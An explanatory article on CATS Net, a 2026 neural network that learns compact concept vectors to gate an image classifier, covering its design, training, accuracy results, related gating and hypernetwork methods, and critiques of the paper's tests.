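# CATS Net: a Chinese neural network that forms concepts from images

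## What did the researchers announce?

Five researchers in Beijing designed CATS Net, an artificial neural network (a program that learns from examples), as a model of how people form and use concepts. They published it in *Nature Computational Science* on 19 February 2026. The name comes from its two parts, a concept-abstraction (CA) module and a task-solving (TS) module.

The network learns a list of 20 numbers, called a concept vector, for each category of object in photographs. Given the vector for "apple" and a photograph, it outputs Yes or No to whether the photograph shows an apple. Given another category's vector, the same network checks for that category instead, with no other change. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, trained it on 1,000 categories and report an accuracy between 0.86 and 1.00,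 depending on the category, on photographs kept out of the training. Accuracy here is the share of correct answers when half the test pairs match and half do not, so guessing scores 0.5. They also transferred vectors from one network to others that had never trained on those categories, and these networks averaged 0.73. They then compared the vectors with brain scans of 26 people naming pictures. The match with the visual region they examined was statistically clear but slight, with a correlation of about 0.04.

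The five authors are Liangxuan Guo, Haoyang Chen, Yang Chen, Yanchao Bi and Shan Yu. They come from two groups, one led by Yu at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one led by Bi at Peking University's School of Psychological and Cognitive Sciences. Guo and Yang Chen ran the experiments on the networks, Haoyang Chen and Guo analysed the models and the brain scans, and Yang Chen, Bi and Yu supervised the work.

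The journal received the manuscript on 24 May 2025 and accepted it on 13 January 2026. The team had posted a preprint on arXiv on 5 January, eight days before acceptance, so the preprint is probably close to what the journal printed. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the work in Chinese on 26 February, in a short piece by Liu (2026), *模拟人类概念生成 科研团队提出新型神经网络框架*. Its English report, *Chinese Researchers Create Neural Network for Modeling Human Concept Formation* (2026), followed on 3 March and added a claim about learning from sound, though no experiment in the paper involved sound.

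The design is almost three years older than the announcement. *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication* (Chen, Guo and Yu, 2023) described a network called SEA-net, for "symbol emergence artificial network". It had the same two modules (the CA module had another name), the same 20 numbers per category and the same alternation between training the network and training the numbers. On a set of 100 categories, its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.92, and one SEA-net could already pass a category to another. The 2026 paper mainly adds a much larger set of images and comparisons with human data, including brain scans that Bi's group had published earlier.

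### Forming a concept and understanding one

Someone who has eaten many dinners can hear the words "last night's dinner" and recall the table, the food and the company when none of them are present. Chen and colleagues started from this ability and divided it into two parts. *Concept formation* compresses detailed information from the senses and movement into a compact representation. They cite earlier estimates that describing human concepts takes between 20 and several hundred dimensions, meaning separate numbers. *Concept understanding* uses the compact representation to reactivate the sensory and motor states it came from, and a person can also combine it with other representations. CATS Net models formation by learning the 20 numbers, and understanding by using them to reconfigure the TS module so that it performs the matching task.

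The researchers think other AI systems do at most part of this. Yang Chen told Science and Technology Daily (Lu, 2026, *新型神经网络让AI实现类人概念形成、理解与交流*) that mainstream systems either mix their knowledge into a vast number of parameters, from which it is hard to extract, or depend heavily on language that people have already produced. A network of the first kind may recognise apples very well, but it has no separable apple concept that someone could take out and give to another network, as they easily could with the twenty numbers CATS Net uses for a concept.

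The team's framing draws on two older ideas. One comes from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose *Course in General Linguistics* appeared in 1916. Saussure argued that a word joins "not a thing and a name, but a concept and a sound-image", the sound-image being the mental impression of the word's sound. He called the concept the *signified* and the sound-image the *signifier*. For the Latin word *arbor*, the signifier is the impression of its two syllables and the signified is the idea of a tree. An actual tree is neither. Chen and colleagues open their paper with Saussure but write of "signified" referents that are physically absent, which treats the signified as the object rather than the idea. This slip does their argument little harm, but Saussure's distinction helps explain the 20 numbers. They act as both signifier and signified, because they are the message that passes between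 networks and also its content. The team's terminology has changed accordingly, from "symbols" in the 2023 paper to "concept vectors" in 2026.

The other idea is the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning for the system itself, when their meaning seemed "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". *Apple* in a computer's database means apple because a person reads it that way. Harnad's illustration, which *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also uses, is a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and go on for ever, finding only more Chinese. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad aimed this at symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and was hopeful of a solution. Harnad proposed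 a hybrid system, in which the names of categories rest on sensory representations and symbolic reasoning builds on them.

CATS Net resembles that proposal. A concept vector gets its content from what it makes the network do with pictures, not from other symbols. Whether this counts as *understanding* depends on what one requires of it, and the team requires rather little. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a person who knows no Chinese giving fitting Chinese replies by following a rulebook, and concluded that handling symbols by rule is not understanding them. In the 2023 paper, Chen, Guo and Yu replied that a network understands the symbol for an apple if the symbol can set up a structure that tells apples from other things. The 2026 paper uses essentially the same test.

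The test has a clear pass or fail result, which is a merit, but it is easy to pass. A person who has the concept of an apple knows that apples grow on trees and can be baked, whereas the vector supports only a single judgement about a picture. The network also does less than the dinner example suggests. A listener can imagine a dinner without seeing one, but CATS Net needs a picture for every answer, and the vector alone produces nothing. As in the example, the vector can set the network up before any picture arrives, and a network can receive a vector for something absent from its training. In Guangming Daily's *AI离成为“人”还有多远?* (2026), Yu described CATS Net as still confined to visual tasks and unable to merge its concepts with emotion, memory and experience as people do.

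### Some machine learning

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function. In the notation of *A neural network model of perception and reasoning* (2020) the output is

σ(**w** · **x** + b),

where **x** is the list of inputs, **w** the list of weights, b the constant and σ the fixed function. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights 0.5 and −1, and the constant 1. The sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. One common choice of σ, known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the unit puts out 0. Another, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and here it gives about 0.27. CATS Net uses both, ReLU in the TS module and the sigmoid in the CA module. A layer is many such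 units side by side, and the weights and constants, together the network's *parameters*, hold what the network has learned.

At the start the weights are random and the answers worthless. Training improves them with labelled examples, which are inputs that come with the right answer. For CATS Net an example consists of a photograph, a concept vector and the correct Yes or No. A formula called the *loss* measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w: how fast the loss L would rise if that weight went up a little. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

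w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η, the *learning rate*, sets the size of the step. This is *gradient descent*. *Backpropagation* is the bookkeeping that finds all the slopes together by working backwards from the output. One pass through the whole collection of examples is an *epoch*. Because a large network can simply memorise its examples, researchers measure accuracy on images they have held back.

Gradient descent can also adjust the numbers that go into the network while the weights stay fixed, because the same calculus gives a slope for any number that affects the answer. CATS Net gets its concept vectors this way.

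A *vector* here is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space. Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and twenty fix a point in a space of 20 dimensions. Nobody can picture 20 dimensions, but the distance between two points is calculated in the usual way, by subtracting the lists number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Another common measure is the angle between two vectors, seen from the zero point. The *concept space* of a CATS Net is the 20-dimensional space that contains all its concept vectors. If the vectors for "bus" and "train" are close together and "tulip" is far from both, the arrangement carries information about how the categories relate. Much of the paper is about such arrangements.

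The team used two well-known public collections of photographs, ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-100. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 categories and 50,000 evaluation images. The team trained 30 CATS Nets on it, each from a different random start, and used them for the main accuracy results and the comparison with the brain. CIFAR-100 is smaller, with 100 categories, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels, but it still takes 3,072 numbers to represent (three colour values per pixel), compared with 20 for the concept vector of a whole category. The team used CIFAR-100 for the experiments in which one network passes a concept to another, because these required 100 teacher–student pairs, each with a different category missing from the student's training.

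### Patent, code and follow-up

The authors declare no competing interests in the preprint, but the journal's record of the article lists a Chinese patent on the concept-generation process, held by the Institute of Automation. The institute may therefore have a commercial stake in the method. Employers commonly hold patents on their researchers' work, and this one casts no doubt on the measurements.

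Chen and colleagues state that the code for all their results is on GitHub and Zenodo and the brain scans are on the Open Science Framework, all public repositories. Both image collections and the descriptions of human concepts they used for comparison are also public. They do not mention the 30 trained networks in their statements, so anyone repeating the work may have to train new ones.

Yu told Lu that systems able to form their own concepts might one day help with scientific exploration, and that keeping them in line with human values would be a key question for the next stage of research. Neither an independent replication nor a follow-up from the team seems to have appeared by early December 2026. An ordinary university laboratory could probably repeat at least the image experiments, because the team trained its ImageNet-1k networks for only five epochs and started from an image network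 that others had already trained.

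## How can 20 numbers tell a network what to look for?

CATS Net first processes a photograph of an apple and the concept vector for "apple" separately. The photograph goes to the backbone, an image network that other researchers had already trained to sort pictures into the same 1,000 ImageNet categories. Chen and colleagues used ResNet50, a 50-layer network from 2015. They also tried a Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. It did about as well, but the team kept ResNet50 because it needs less computing.

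The backbone reduces the photograph to 2,048 features. Each feature is a number that rises when the picture contains a certain visual pattern. One might rise for fur and another for glossy curves, though many can't be described so simply. The features then enter the TS module, whose layers have 2,048, 100, 100 and 2 units. The first layer holds the features, the next two combine them, and the last has one unit for Yes and one for No. The unit with the larger number gives the answer.

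On its own, the TS module would always give the same answer for the same picture. The concept vector changes the answer through the CA module, whose layers have 20, 2,048, 100 and 100 units. The first 20 units hold the concept vector. Every unit in the later layers uses the sigmoid function to output a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1. Each feature has one gate, and so does each unit in the TS module's two layers of 100, for a total of 2,248.

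Gating is multiplication. If **x** is the list of numbers about to enter a TS layer and **g** the matching list of gates, the layer receives

**z** = **x** ⊙ **g**,

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists element by element. CATS Net does this three times. With **c** for the concept vector, **x**₀ for the 2,048 features, A for the weights of the CA module and W for those of the TS module, the whole calculation is

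**g**₁ = σ(A₁**c**), **g**₂ = σ(A₂**g**₁), **g**₃ = σ(A₃**g**₂)

**x**₁ = ReLU(W₁(**x**₀ ⊙ **g**₁)), **x**₂ = ReLU(W₂(**x**₁ ⊙ **g**₂)), **y** = W₃(**x**₂ ⊙ **g**₃),

where **y** holds the scores for Yes and No. (These lines leave out the constants and a rescaling step called batch normalisation.) The paper's notation is loose at one point. Its equations attach the symbol **g** to the sums before the sigmoid, while its text describes control signals between 0 and 1, which fits only the numbers after it.

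The CA module doesn't use the photograph, so its gates for "apple" are the same for every picture. Someone searching a thousand photographs for apples could calculate them just once. The backbone doesn't use the concept vector, so it turns a given photograph into the same 2,048 features whatever the concept. If it has discarded a detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, no concept vector can recover that detail.

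### The same picture under two concepts

A toy network with four features shows how gates can reverse an answer. The features measure how red, round, furry and pointed the contents of a picture are. An apple with a leaf on its stalk scores 3, 2, 0 and 1. The Yes unit adds up the gated features, each with a weight of 1. The No unit always outputs 2, so the network answers Yes when the sum exceeds 2.

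| Feature | Picture | Gate for "apple" | Product | Gate for "cat" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Round | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Furry | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pointed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yes score | | | **4.4** | | **1.3** |

The picture gets Yes under "apple" (4.4 against 2) and No under "cat" (1.3 against 2). A picture of a curled-up cat, with features 0, 1, 3 and 2, gets No under "apple" (1.3) and Yes under "cat" (4.4). Without gates, both pictures would score 6, and the network could not tell them apart.

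There is another way to read the same arithmetic. The score of unit i in a layer is the sum over all features k of W_ik × (x_k × g_k). Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, this equals the sum of (W_ik × g_k) × x_k. For the whole layer,

W(**x** ⊙ **g**) = (W · diag(**g**)) **x**,

where diag(**g**) is a square table with the gates along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. On the left the gates change the picture's features and leave the weights alone. On the right they leave the features alone and change the weights. In the toy network the shared weights are 1, 1, 1 and 1, but under "apple" they act as 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and under "cat" as 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Each concept vector thus selects, in effect, its own classifier, although the stored weights never move. Chen and colleagues describe gating at a single layer as scaling the data, and gating at several layers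 as equivalent to having several different sets of TS parameters. The algebra shows that both descriptions already fit a single layer.

A gate between 0 and 1 can only weaken a feature, so a feature gains strength only relative to others that the gates weaken more. A gate also can't reverse a feature's effect. If greenness counts towards Yes in the shared weights, no gate can make it count towards No. The layers of 100 units can get round this, because one unit can respond to greenness and favour Yes while another responds to greenness and favours No. The next set of gates can then open the first unit for "frog" and the second for "fire engine". This seems to have mattered little in practice. Accuracy was comparable when the team gave the two modules one, three or five layers, even though a one-layer version has no intermediate units to route through.

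After training, only the 20 numbers change from one concept to the next. The TS module's 215,000 connection weights (2,048 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 2) stay the same, as do the CA module's 255,760 (20 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 100 + 100 × 100) and the backbone's roughly 25 million parameters. Twenty numbers are enough because they only have to select one setting from the range that the CA module has learned to produce, not describe an apple. However, the CA module cannot produce most gate patterns, because the 2,048 gates on the features all depend on the same 20 numbers and so cannot vary independently. The 20 numbers are also of little use without the CA module that goes with them. Another CATS Net, trained from a different random start, would turn them into different gates, which is why the team needed a translation module to pass concepts between networks.

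A thousand separate TS modules, one per category, would need 215 million weights. CATS Net does the same job with about 491,000 numbers, including the 20,000 in its concept vectors. A fairer comparison is with ordinary ResNet50, which ends in a single layer with 2,048 weights for each category. Each category therefore has its own list of numbers there too, and anyone could copy the list for "apple" into another classifier built on the same backbone. So Yang Chen's complaint that knowledge in mainstream networks is too mixed together to extract easily fits their earlier layers better than their last one. CATS Net's list is a hundred times shorter, but the network needs nearly half a million shared weights to interpret it.

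### Maps of what matters in a picture

Chen and colleagues also adapted Grad-CAM, a standard method from 2017, to make heat maps showing which parts of a photograph favour a Yes. They report that when the concept vector changes but the photograph stays the same, the bright area moves to the part of the picture that matches the concept.

The method uses the backbone's last layer before its features lose their positions. At that point each feature k is still a coarse grid of values, written A^k, which records how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the picture. In a standard ResNet50 the grid is 7 by 7, and the backbone averages its 49 values to get the single number that it passes on. Grad-CAM calculates how fast the Yes score y would rise if the values in the grid rose, and averages these slopes over the Z positions of the grid. The team multiplied the result by the feature's gate,

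α_k = g₁,k × (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A^k,

to get the importance of feature k under the given concept. The map is then ReLU(Σ α_k A^k): the grids added together, each in proportion to its importance, with negative values set to zero. Finally the team stretched the grid to the size of the photograph.

Taken literally, the formula counts the gate twice. The Yes score depends on feature k only through the product x_k × g_k, so the slope ∂y/∂A^k already contains one factor of g_k, and the team then multiplies by another. A feature with a gate of 0.9 would outweigh an otherwise identical one with a gate of 0.1 by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and maps for different concepts would differ more than the network's calculation justifies. The extra factor is correct if the team's program took the slopes after the gate, which would match the team's stated aim of showing importance "after being gated", but the printed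 formula doesn't specify where the slopes were taken.

The concept vector changes which kinds of pattern count, and the map shows where in the picture those patterns occur. The vector can't direct the network to a particular part of the picture, as the maps might suggest, because the TS module receives only one average per feature and no information about position. In a photograph of a cat beside an apple, the "cat" gates give more weight to fur, so the map highlights the cat.

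Any two concept vectors that produce different gates will generally produce different maps, even in a badly trained network. Training has to make the bright area fall on the right object. The published examples show this for the pictures the team chose, but Chen and colleagues give no figure for how often it happens across the test images. The result also depends partly on the backbone, whose features already separated these categories well.

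Even a well-placed map does not prove that the bright area caused the answer. The slopes describe the effect of very small changes, and the network may respond quite differently to a large one, such as removing the whole object. The method also sets negative values to zero, so the map hides whatever counted against a Yes. It can light up part of a picture even when the answer is No. The paper does not report a more direct test, which would be to cover the bright area and see whether Yes turns into No, then cover an equally large area elsewhere and see whether the answer stays the same.

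### Earlier networks with a second input

Chen and colleagues say that an earlier network from Yu's group inspired the design. In *Continual Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018) wanted a network that could respond to the same input differently depending on the task. They based it on the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that helps people and other primates select what matters for a task. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, and Yang Chen and Shan Yu worked on both it and the CATS Net paper.

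Their test used photographs of celebrities' faces and 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is male or attractive. An image network supplied a list of features **F** for each face, and a further layer calculated

**Y** = ReLU(W**F**) ⊙ **C**,

where the control signals **C** depended on the attribute in question. A single classifier then read **Y**. It averaged about 90 per cent accuracy over the 40 attributes, very close to a conventional system with 40 separate classifiers. The multiplication by **C** is the same operation as CATS Net's gating, since scaling what leaves one layer is the same as scaling what enters the next. But this network had one gated layer where CATS Net has three, and the weights W feeding that layer were random and stayed so. It also learned the attributes one after another, with a special training rule to stop new ones from erasing old ones. CATS Net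 trains on all its categories together.

The control signals have changed from paper to paper. In the first version, *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2018), they were random numbers between 0 and 1, with a new list for every attribute. The researchers suggested that a separate network might one day produce them, and in the final version one did. That network took a word vector for the attribute's name (a list of numbers calculated from how the word is used in large collections of text) and turned it into control signals, much as the CA module turns a concept vector into gates. SEA-net, the team's 2023 network, replaced the word vectors with vectors learned from the pictures, and CATS Net does the same.

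Image-recognition networks already used gates between 0 and 1. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, added them to existing networks, including ResNet50, and won that year's ImageNet competition with an error rate about a quarter lower than the previous winner's. Their method averages each feature over the picture, passes the averages through two small layers and a sigmoid, and multiplies each feature by the resulting gate. Researchers still build on it, for instance in *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026). Squeeze-and-excitation gates depend only on the picture, so nobody can use them to make the network check for a cat instead of an apple.

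*FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017), short for feature-wise linear modulation, is a closer relative in this respect. It uses a written question to steer an image network. One network reads the question and produces two numbers for each feature F, a scale γ and a shift β, and the image network then uses γF + β in place of F. The test, CLEVR, pairs computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions such as how many green objects are the same size as the green metal block. FiLM answered 97.7 per cent of the questions correctly, against 92.6 per cent for people. Perez and colleagues also mapped the parts of the scene the network used for each answer and found them near the relevant objects. Their explanation, which also applies to CATS Net's heat maps, is that changing the strength of features indirectly changes which places affect the output.

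CATS Net's gating is FiLM with β fixed at 0 and γ confined between 0 and 1, and this restriction may reduce its accuracy. When FiLM's scales were unrestricted, they ranged from −15 to 19, and 36 per cent were negative, but a sigmoid gate cannot produce negative scales. When Perez and colleagues confined γ between 0 and 1 and left β free, accuracy on their validation questions fell from 97.4 to 95.9 per cent, the same as with no scaling. CATS Net may lose less, because answering Yes or No about one category is simpler than answering questions about crowded scenes. Chen and colleagues varied the backbone, vector length, number of layers and training method, but they report no trial of a different kind of gate.

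FiLM's steering numbers could also be meaningfully added and subtracted. A FiLM network that had never seen a cyan cube in training could count cyan cubes if it received the numbers for "cyan spheres" plus those for "brown cubes" minus those for "brown spheres". This method raised accuracy from 71.5 to 80.7 per cent on the questions where it could be used, about a third of the test. Researchers were thus already treating such lists as meaningful nearly nine years before CATS Net.

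All these designs except squeeze-and-excitation, whose gates need no second input, belong to a broader family that Perez and colleagues mention, the *hypernetworks*, in which one network produces the weights of another. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces the idea to 1992, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "slow" network that learns to adjust the weights of a "fast" one. Ha, Dai and Le named the family in *HyperNetworks* (2016). In one experiment on handwritten digits, their hypernetwork generated 12,544 weights from a learned list of just 4 numbers, and accuracy was only slightly lower than a conventional network's (99.24 per cent against 99.28). For larger networks, producing every weight took too much memory, so they had the hypernetwork scale the rows of a fixed weight table instead, and noted that this amounts to element-by-element multiplication. CATS Net uses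 the same shortcut but scales the columns, as W · diag(**g**) shows.

The CATS Net preprint cites the squeeze-and-excitation paper and the work by Zeng and colleagues, but not FiLM or hypernetworks, so a reader who first meets gating there may think it is newer than it is. Steering a network by category is not new either, since *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists class identity among the inputs that hypernetworks commonly use. Ha and colleagues had already used gradient descent to learn the steering numbers, but their 4 numbers stood for a layer of the network and had no meaning outside it. In CATS Net, as in SEA-net before it, the learned numbers stand for a category of things in the world, and the team can transfer them to another network.

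## How is a concept learned, and how accurate is it?

The 20 numbers that represent "apple" start out random, as do the network's weights. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of 20 numbers and assigned one to each ImageNet category. At this stage the set for "apple" has nothing to do with apples, and swapping it with the set for "tractor" would make no difference.

They then paired half the photographs with the vector for their own category, and each of the others with the vector for a random wrong category. The correct answer was Yes for the matching pairs and No for the rest. These answers follow from ImageNet's labels, which people supplied. ImageNet-1k has about 1.28 million training photographs, so in a single epoch each vector is paired, on average, with about 640 photographs that match it and 640 that don't.

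Training alternates each epoch between a network phase, in which gradient descent adjusts the weights of the CA and TS modules while the vectors stay fixed, and a concept phase, in which only the vectors change. It starts with the network phase and stops after five epochs, which, taken literally, means the weights are trained for three epochs and the vectors for two. SEA-net, the 2023 predecessor, needed 2,000 epochs on the much smaller CIFAR-100.

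The loss in both phases is the *cross-entropy*, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. With two output units, the probability of Yes is σ(Yes score − No score), where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is close to 0 for a confident correct answer, 0.69 for an even guess, and large for a confident mistake.

A miniature version of the concept phase shows how a vector improves while the network stands still. Let the concept vector be a single number c, now at 0, and let the picture, an apple, have a single feature, redness, with the value 3. The gate is σ(2c) = 0.5, so the Yes score is 1.5. The No unit always outputs 2. The network therefore answers No, with a probability of only 0.38 for Yes. The slope of the loss is

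∂L/∂c = −(1 − 0.38) × 3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 2 = −0.93,

which means that raising c lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.5, c moves to 0.47. The gate opens to 0.72, the Yes score climbs to 2.15, and the answer becomes Yes. In the real network every vector gets nudges like this from all its pictures, and the ones that don't match push it towards No.

In both phases the team also added random noise to the vectors, up to 0.1 in either direction on each of the 20 numbers. Over 20 dimensions, this typically moves a point by about 0.26. The network therefore has to give the right answers from anywhere in a small region around each vector, and it will confuse two categories whose regions overlap. Chen and colleagues found that the noise made the network better at telling categories apart. They left it out in testing.

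Training the weights and vectors together in one phase worked about as well as alternating between them in two. The team prefers two phases because it is easier to follow how the vectors develop, and they take the result to imply that a network can learn concepts independently of its weights. The alternating scheme is weak evidence for that, since each phase builds on the results of the other. A better test, which the team also ran, is whether a trained network can learn a new concept with its weights frozen.

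The researchers tried vectors of 10, 20 and 100 numbers, with five networks for each variant. They chose 20 as a compromise between compactness and capacity. The paper calls the chosen set-up "optimal" in one place but describes several alternatives as comparable in another. "Comparable" seems more accurate.

### What an accuracy of 0.95 means

The paper's text gives a range of 0.86 to 1.00 per category but no overall average. The comparisons below imply an average of about 0.963 over the 30 ImageNet-1k networks.

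These figures come from a fairly easy test. The wrong vectors are chosen at random, so they usually differ greatly from the right one. A picture wrongly paired with "apple" is far more likely to show a lorry or a lizard than a pear. About 120 of the 1,000 categories are dogs. If the network answered Yes to every dog when given the vector for "Norwich terrier", it would accept all the Norwich terriers and wrongly accept about 12 per cent of the other pictures, for an accuracy of 0.94. So a score in the middle of the reported range doesn't show whether the network can separate a category from its closest neighbours. A test with only similar categories as the wrong answers would show this, but the paper doesn't include one.

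The even split between matches and non-matches matters too. Imagine an archive of 100,000 photographs, of which 100 show an apple, and a network that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It finds 95 of the apples. It also answers Yes to 5 per cent of the remaining 99,900 pictures, which is 4,995 false alarms. Of its 5,090 Yes answers only 95 are correct, or about 2 per cent. In general the share of correct Yes answers is

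πh / (πh + (1 − π)(1 − r)),

where π is the share of pictures that match, h the accuracy on matches and r the accuracy on non-matches. When half the pictures match, as in the team's test, the same network's Yes answers are 95 per cent correct.

The share of Yes answers that are right depends on how the errors divide between missed images and false Yes answers. A network with h = 0.93 and r = 0.99 has a combined accuracy of 0.96, and about 8.5 per cent of its Yes answers in the archive would be right. If the two values are swapped, the combined accuracy stays the same but the share falls to 1.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues give only the combined figure, so readers can't work out from the paper how useful CATS Net would be for searching a large collection.

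These measurements can't be compared directly with the accuracies usually quoted for ImageNet, which come from a different task, though that doesn't make them wrong. An ordinary classifier must choose one label out of 1,000, so guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Yes/No questions. The correct label must also score higher than all 999 others, including those for similar breeds of dog. ResNet50, with the weights the team used, gets about 76 per cent of the evaluation photographs right. That is no worse than 0.96 on Yes/No questions, and may well be harder to achieve.

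To label a photograph, CATS Net would have to check it against all 1,000 vectors. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it would answer Yes to about 50 wrong ones on average, besides the right one. It could then choose the vector with the strongest Yes, but the paper reports no accuracy for this method. The paper also doesn't report how well ordinary ResNet50 would answer the Yes/No questions by checking whether its score for "apple", for example, passes a threshold. I expect that simple method to do well, since the backbone had already learned these 1,000 categories. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 0.963 is due to the two modules CATS Net adds.

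### Random codes do nearly as well

The team also tested whether the vectors need to be learned. They trained some networks with the vectors fixed at their random starting values, and others with fixed word vectors for the category names, which the paper calls Word2Vec. Where the paper gives only a difference in accuracy, the table shows that difference added to or subtracted from the printed accuracy of 0.944.

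| Vector for each category | Layers in each module | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 20 numbers | 3 | about 0.963 |
| Random, frozen | 3 | 0.944 |
| Word2Vec, frozen | 3 | about 0.935 |
| Learned, 20 numbers | 1 | 0.954 |
| Random, frozen | 1 | 0.793 |

Learned vectors beat frozen random ones by 0.0192 in accuracy and frozen Word2Vec ones by 0.0279. Both differences are statistically significant, and the first amounts to about a third fewer errors. But random vectors contain no information about the concepts they stand for, and a network using them still reached 0.944. Its CA module had learned which gates to produce for each arbitrary vector. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the vectors carry meaning.

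The Word2Vec result supports the same conclusion. Word2Vec vectors capture meaning by placing related words close together, but they performed worst of the three. That closeness may even make it harder to tell two terriers apart. The team also had to compress the vectors from 300 numbers to 20, which loses information. The vectors may also have been too small in scale. For SEA-net, Chen and colleagues multiplied the word vectors by ten before using them. The 2026 paper mentions no such step, and without it the training noise might have blurred the vectors.

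Learning the vectors matters much more in a small network. With one layer in each module, accuracy fell to 0.793 with random codes but stayed at 0.954 with learned vectors, higher than random codes achieved with three layers and roughly ten times as many weights. A single layer can't turn 1,000 arbitrary points into 1,000 suitable sets of gates, but training can move learned vectors to points the layer can use. Chen and colleagues conclude that learnable vectors and learnable modules are equally critical. Their results support the narrower claim that only a large enough network can make up for bad codes.

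The last comparison used *one-hot* codes, lists of 1,000 numbers in which a single 1 marks the category and the rest are zeros. The learned codes, which here had 100 numbers instead of 20, scored 0.0043 higher. The reported p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of code made no difference, is 0.0079. With five networks for each type of code, there are 252 ways to divide the ten results into two equal groups, and the smallest p-value such a test can give is 2/252, or 0.0079. Presumably all five networks with learned codes scored higher than all five with one-hot codes, though only slightly.

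Although one-hot codes are fixed, a network that uses them still learns a code for each category in its weights. Multiplying the weight table in the CA module's first layer by a one-hot list picks out one column of the table, so each category gets its own 2,048 weights, which training adjusts freely. That layer needs about 2 million numbers, compared with some 305,000 for the 100-number vectors and their first layer together. Chen and colleagues' other objections to one-hot codes are stronger. Every pair of codes is equally far apart, so the codes can't represent that a bus is more like a train than a tulip. Adding a category also means lengthening every list and enlarging the network.

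### Adding a concept to a finished network

With 20-number vectors, a new category needs only a new point in the existing space. The team froze a network trained on 99 of the CIFAR-100 categories, started a vector for the remaining one at random, and let gradient descent move it. They used two photographs of the new category and one of each old category, 101 in all. The loss has three parts:

L = L_CE(new images, Yes | **c**) + α L_CE(old images, No | **c**) + β L_rep(**c**).

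The first is the cross-entropy on the two new photographs, which should get Yes under the new vector **c**. The second is the cross-entropy on the 99 old ones, which should get No, with a weight of α = 0.5. The third is a *repelling* term that keeps the new vector away from the old vectors **c**ᵢ,

L_rep(**c**) = Σᵢ exp(−|**c**ᵢ − **c**|² / τ),

with β = 0.001 and τ = 0.01.

With these settings the repelling term can hardly matter. An old vector at a distance of 0.1 adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at 0.3 adds about 0.0001. Even if the new vector landed exactly on an old one, the penalty after multiplication by β would be 0.001, whereas an even guess on the photographs gives a loss of 0.69. The second term already keeps the vectors apart. If the vector for "apple" drifted onto the one for "pear", the network would answer Yes to the photograph of a pear, and the loss would rise.

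Because no weight changes, the network's answers for the 99 old categories stay exactly the same. Ordinary retraining does not guarantee this, since networks that learn new tasks often lose the ability to perform old ones. However, the new vector can only select gates that the CA module can already produce.

The 2026 paper uses this procedure mainly to make extra vectors for the translation module and doesn't report its accuracy. In the 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues tested the procedure by treating each CIFAR-100 category in turn as the new one. They repeated the search ten times with different photographs and tested each vector on 100 images of the new category mixed with 2,000 of the old categories. They report accuracy well above chance for every category. But a network that always answered No would be right 95 per cent of the time on that mixture, so the result is meaningful only if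 they gave the two groups equal weight, which the paper doesn't specify.

Some categories, including bee, flatfish, keyboard and worm, did clearly worse when the weights were frozen than when they could change too. These categories also tended to lie at the edge of the map of vectors, far from the rest. The team compared them to the small set of words from which a dictionary can define all its others. Such words have to be learned directly because they can't be formed by recombining what is already known. But full training also used 500 photographs per category, while the frozen search used two, so the worse results may be due to having too few photographs. Running the frozen search with all 500 would separate the two explanations.

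Different random starts also lead to different vectors. The team relied on this to make 96 extra vectors for every category, so many different "apple" vectors work in the same network. Neither paper reports running the same search for a new category in networks trained with frozen random codes. This control would help show what training the vectors contributes. If the search succeeded as often in those networks, the learned arrangement of the old vectors would have contributed little to its success.

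### The same method in larger models

Searching for an input while the model stays frozen was an established technique before SEA-net. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, applied it to T5, a language model from Google. They placed a few learnable vectors in front of the text, in place of a written instruction, and adjusted them by gradient descent on labelled examples. For the largest T5, which has 11 billion weights, five vectors contain 20,480 numbers per task. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English, this *prompt tuning* matched retraining the whole model at the largest size but scored lower at smaller sizes.

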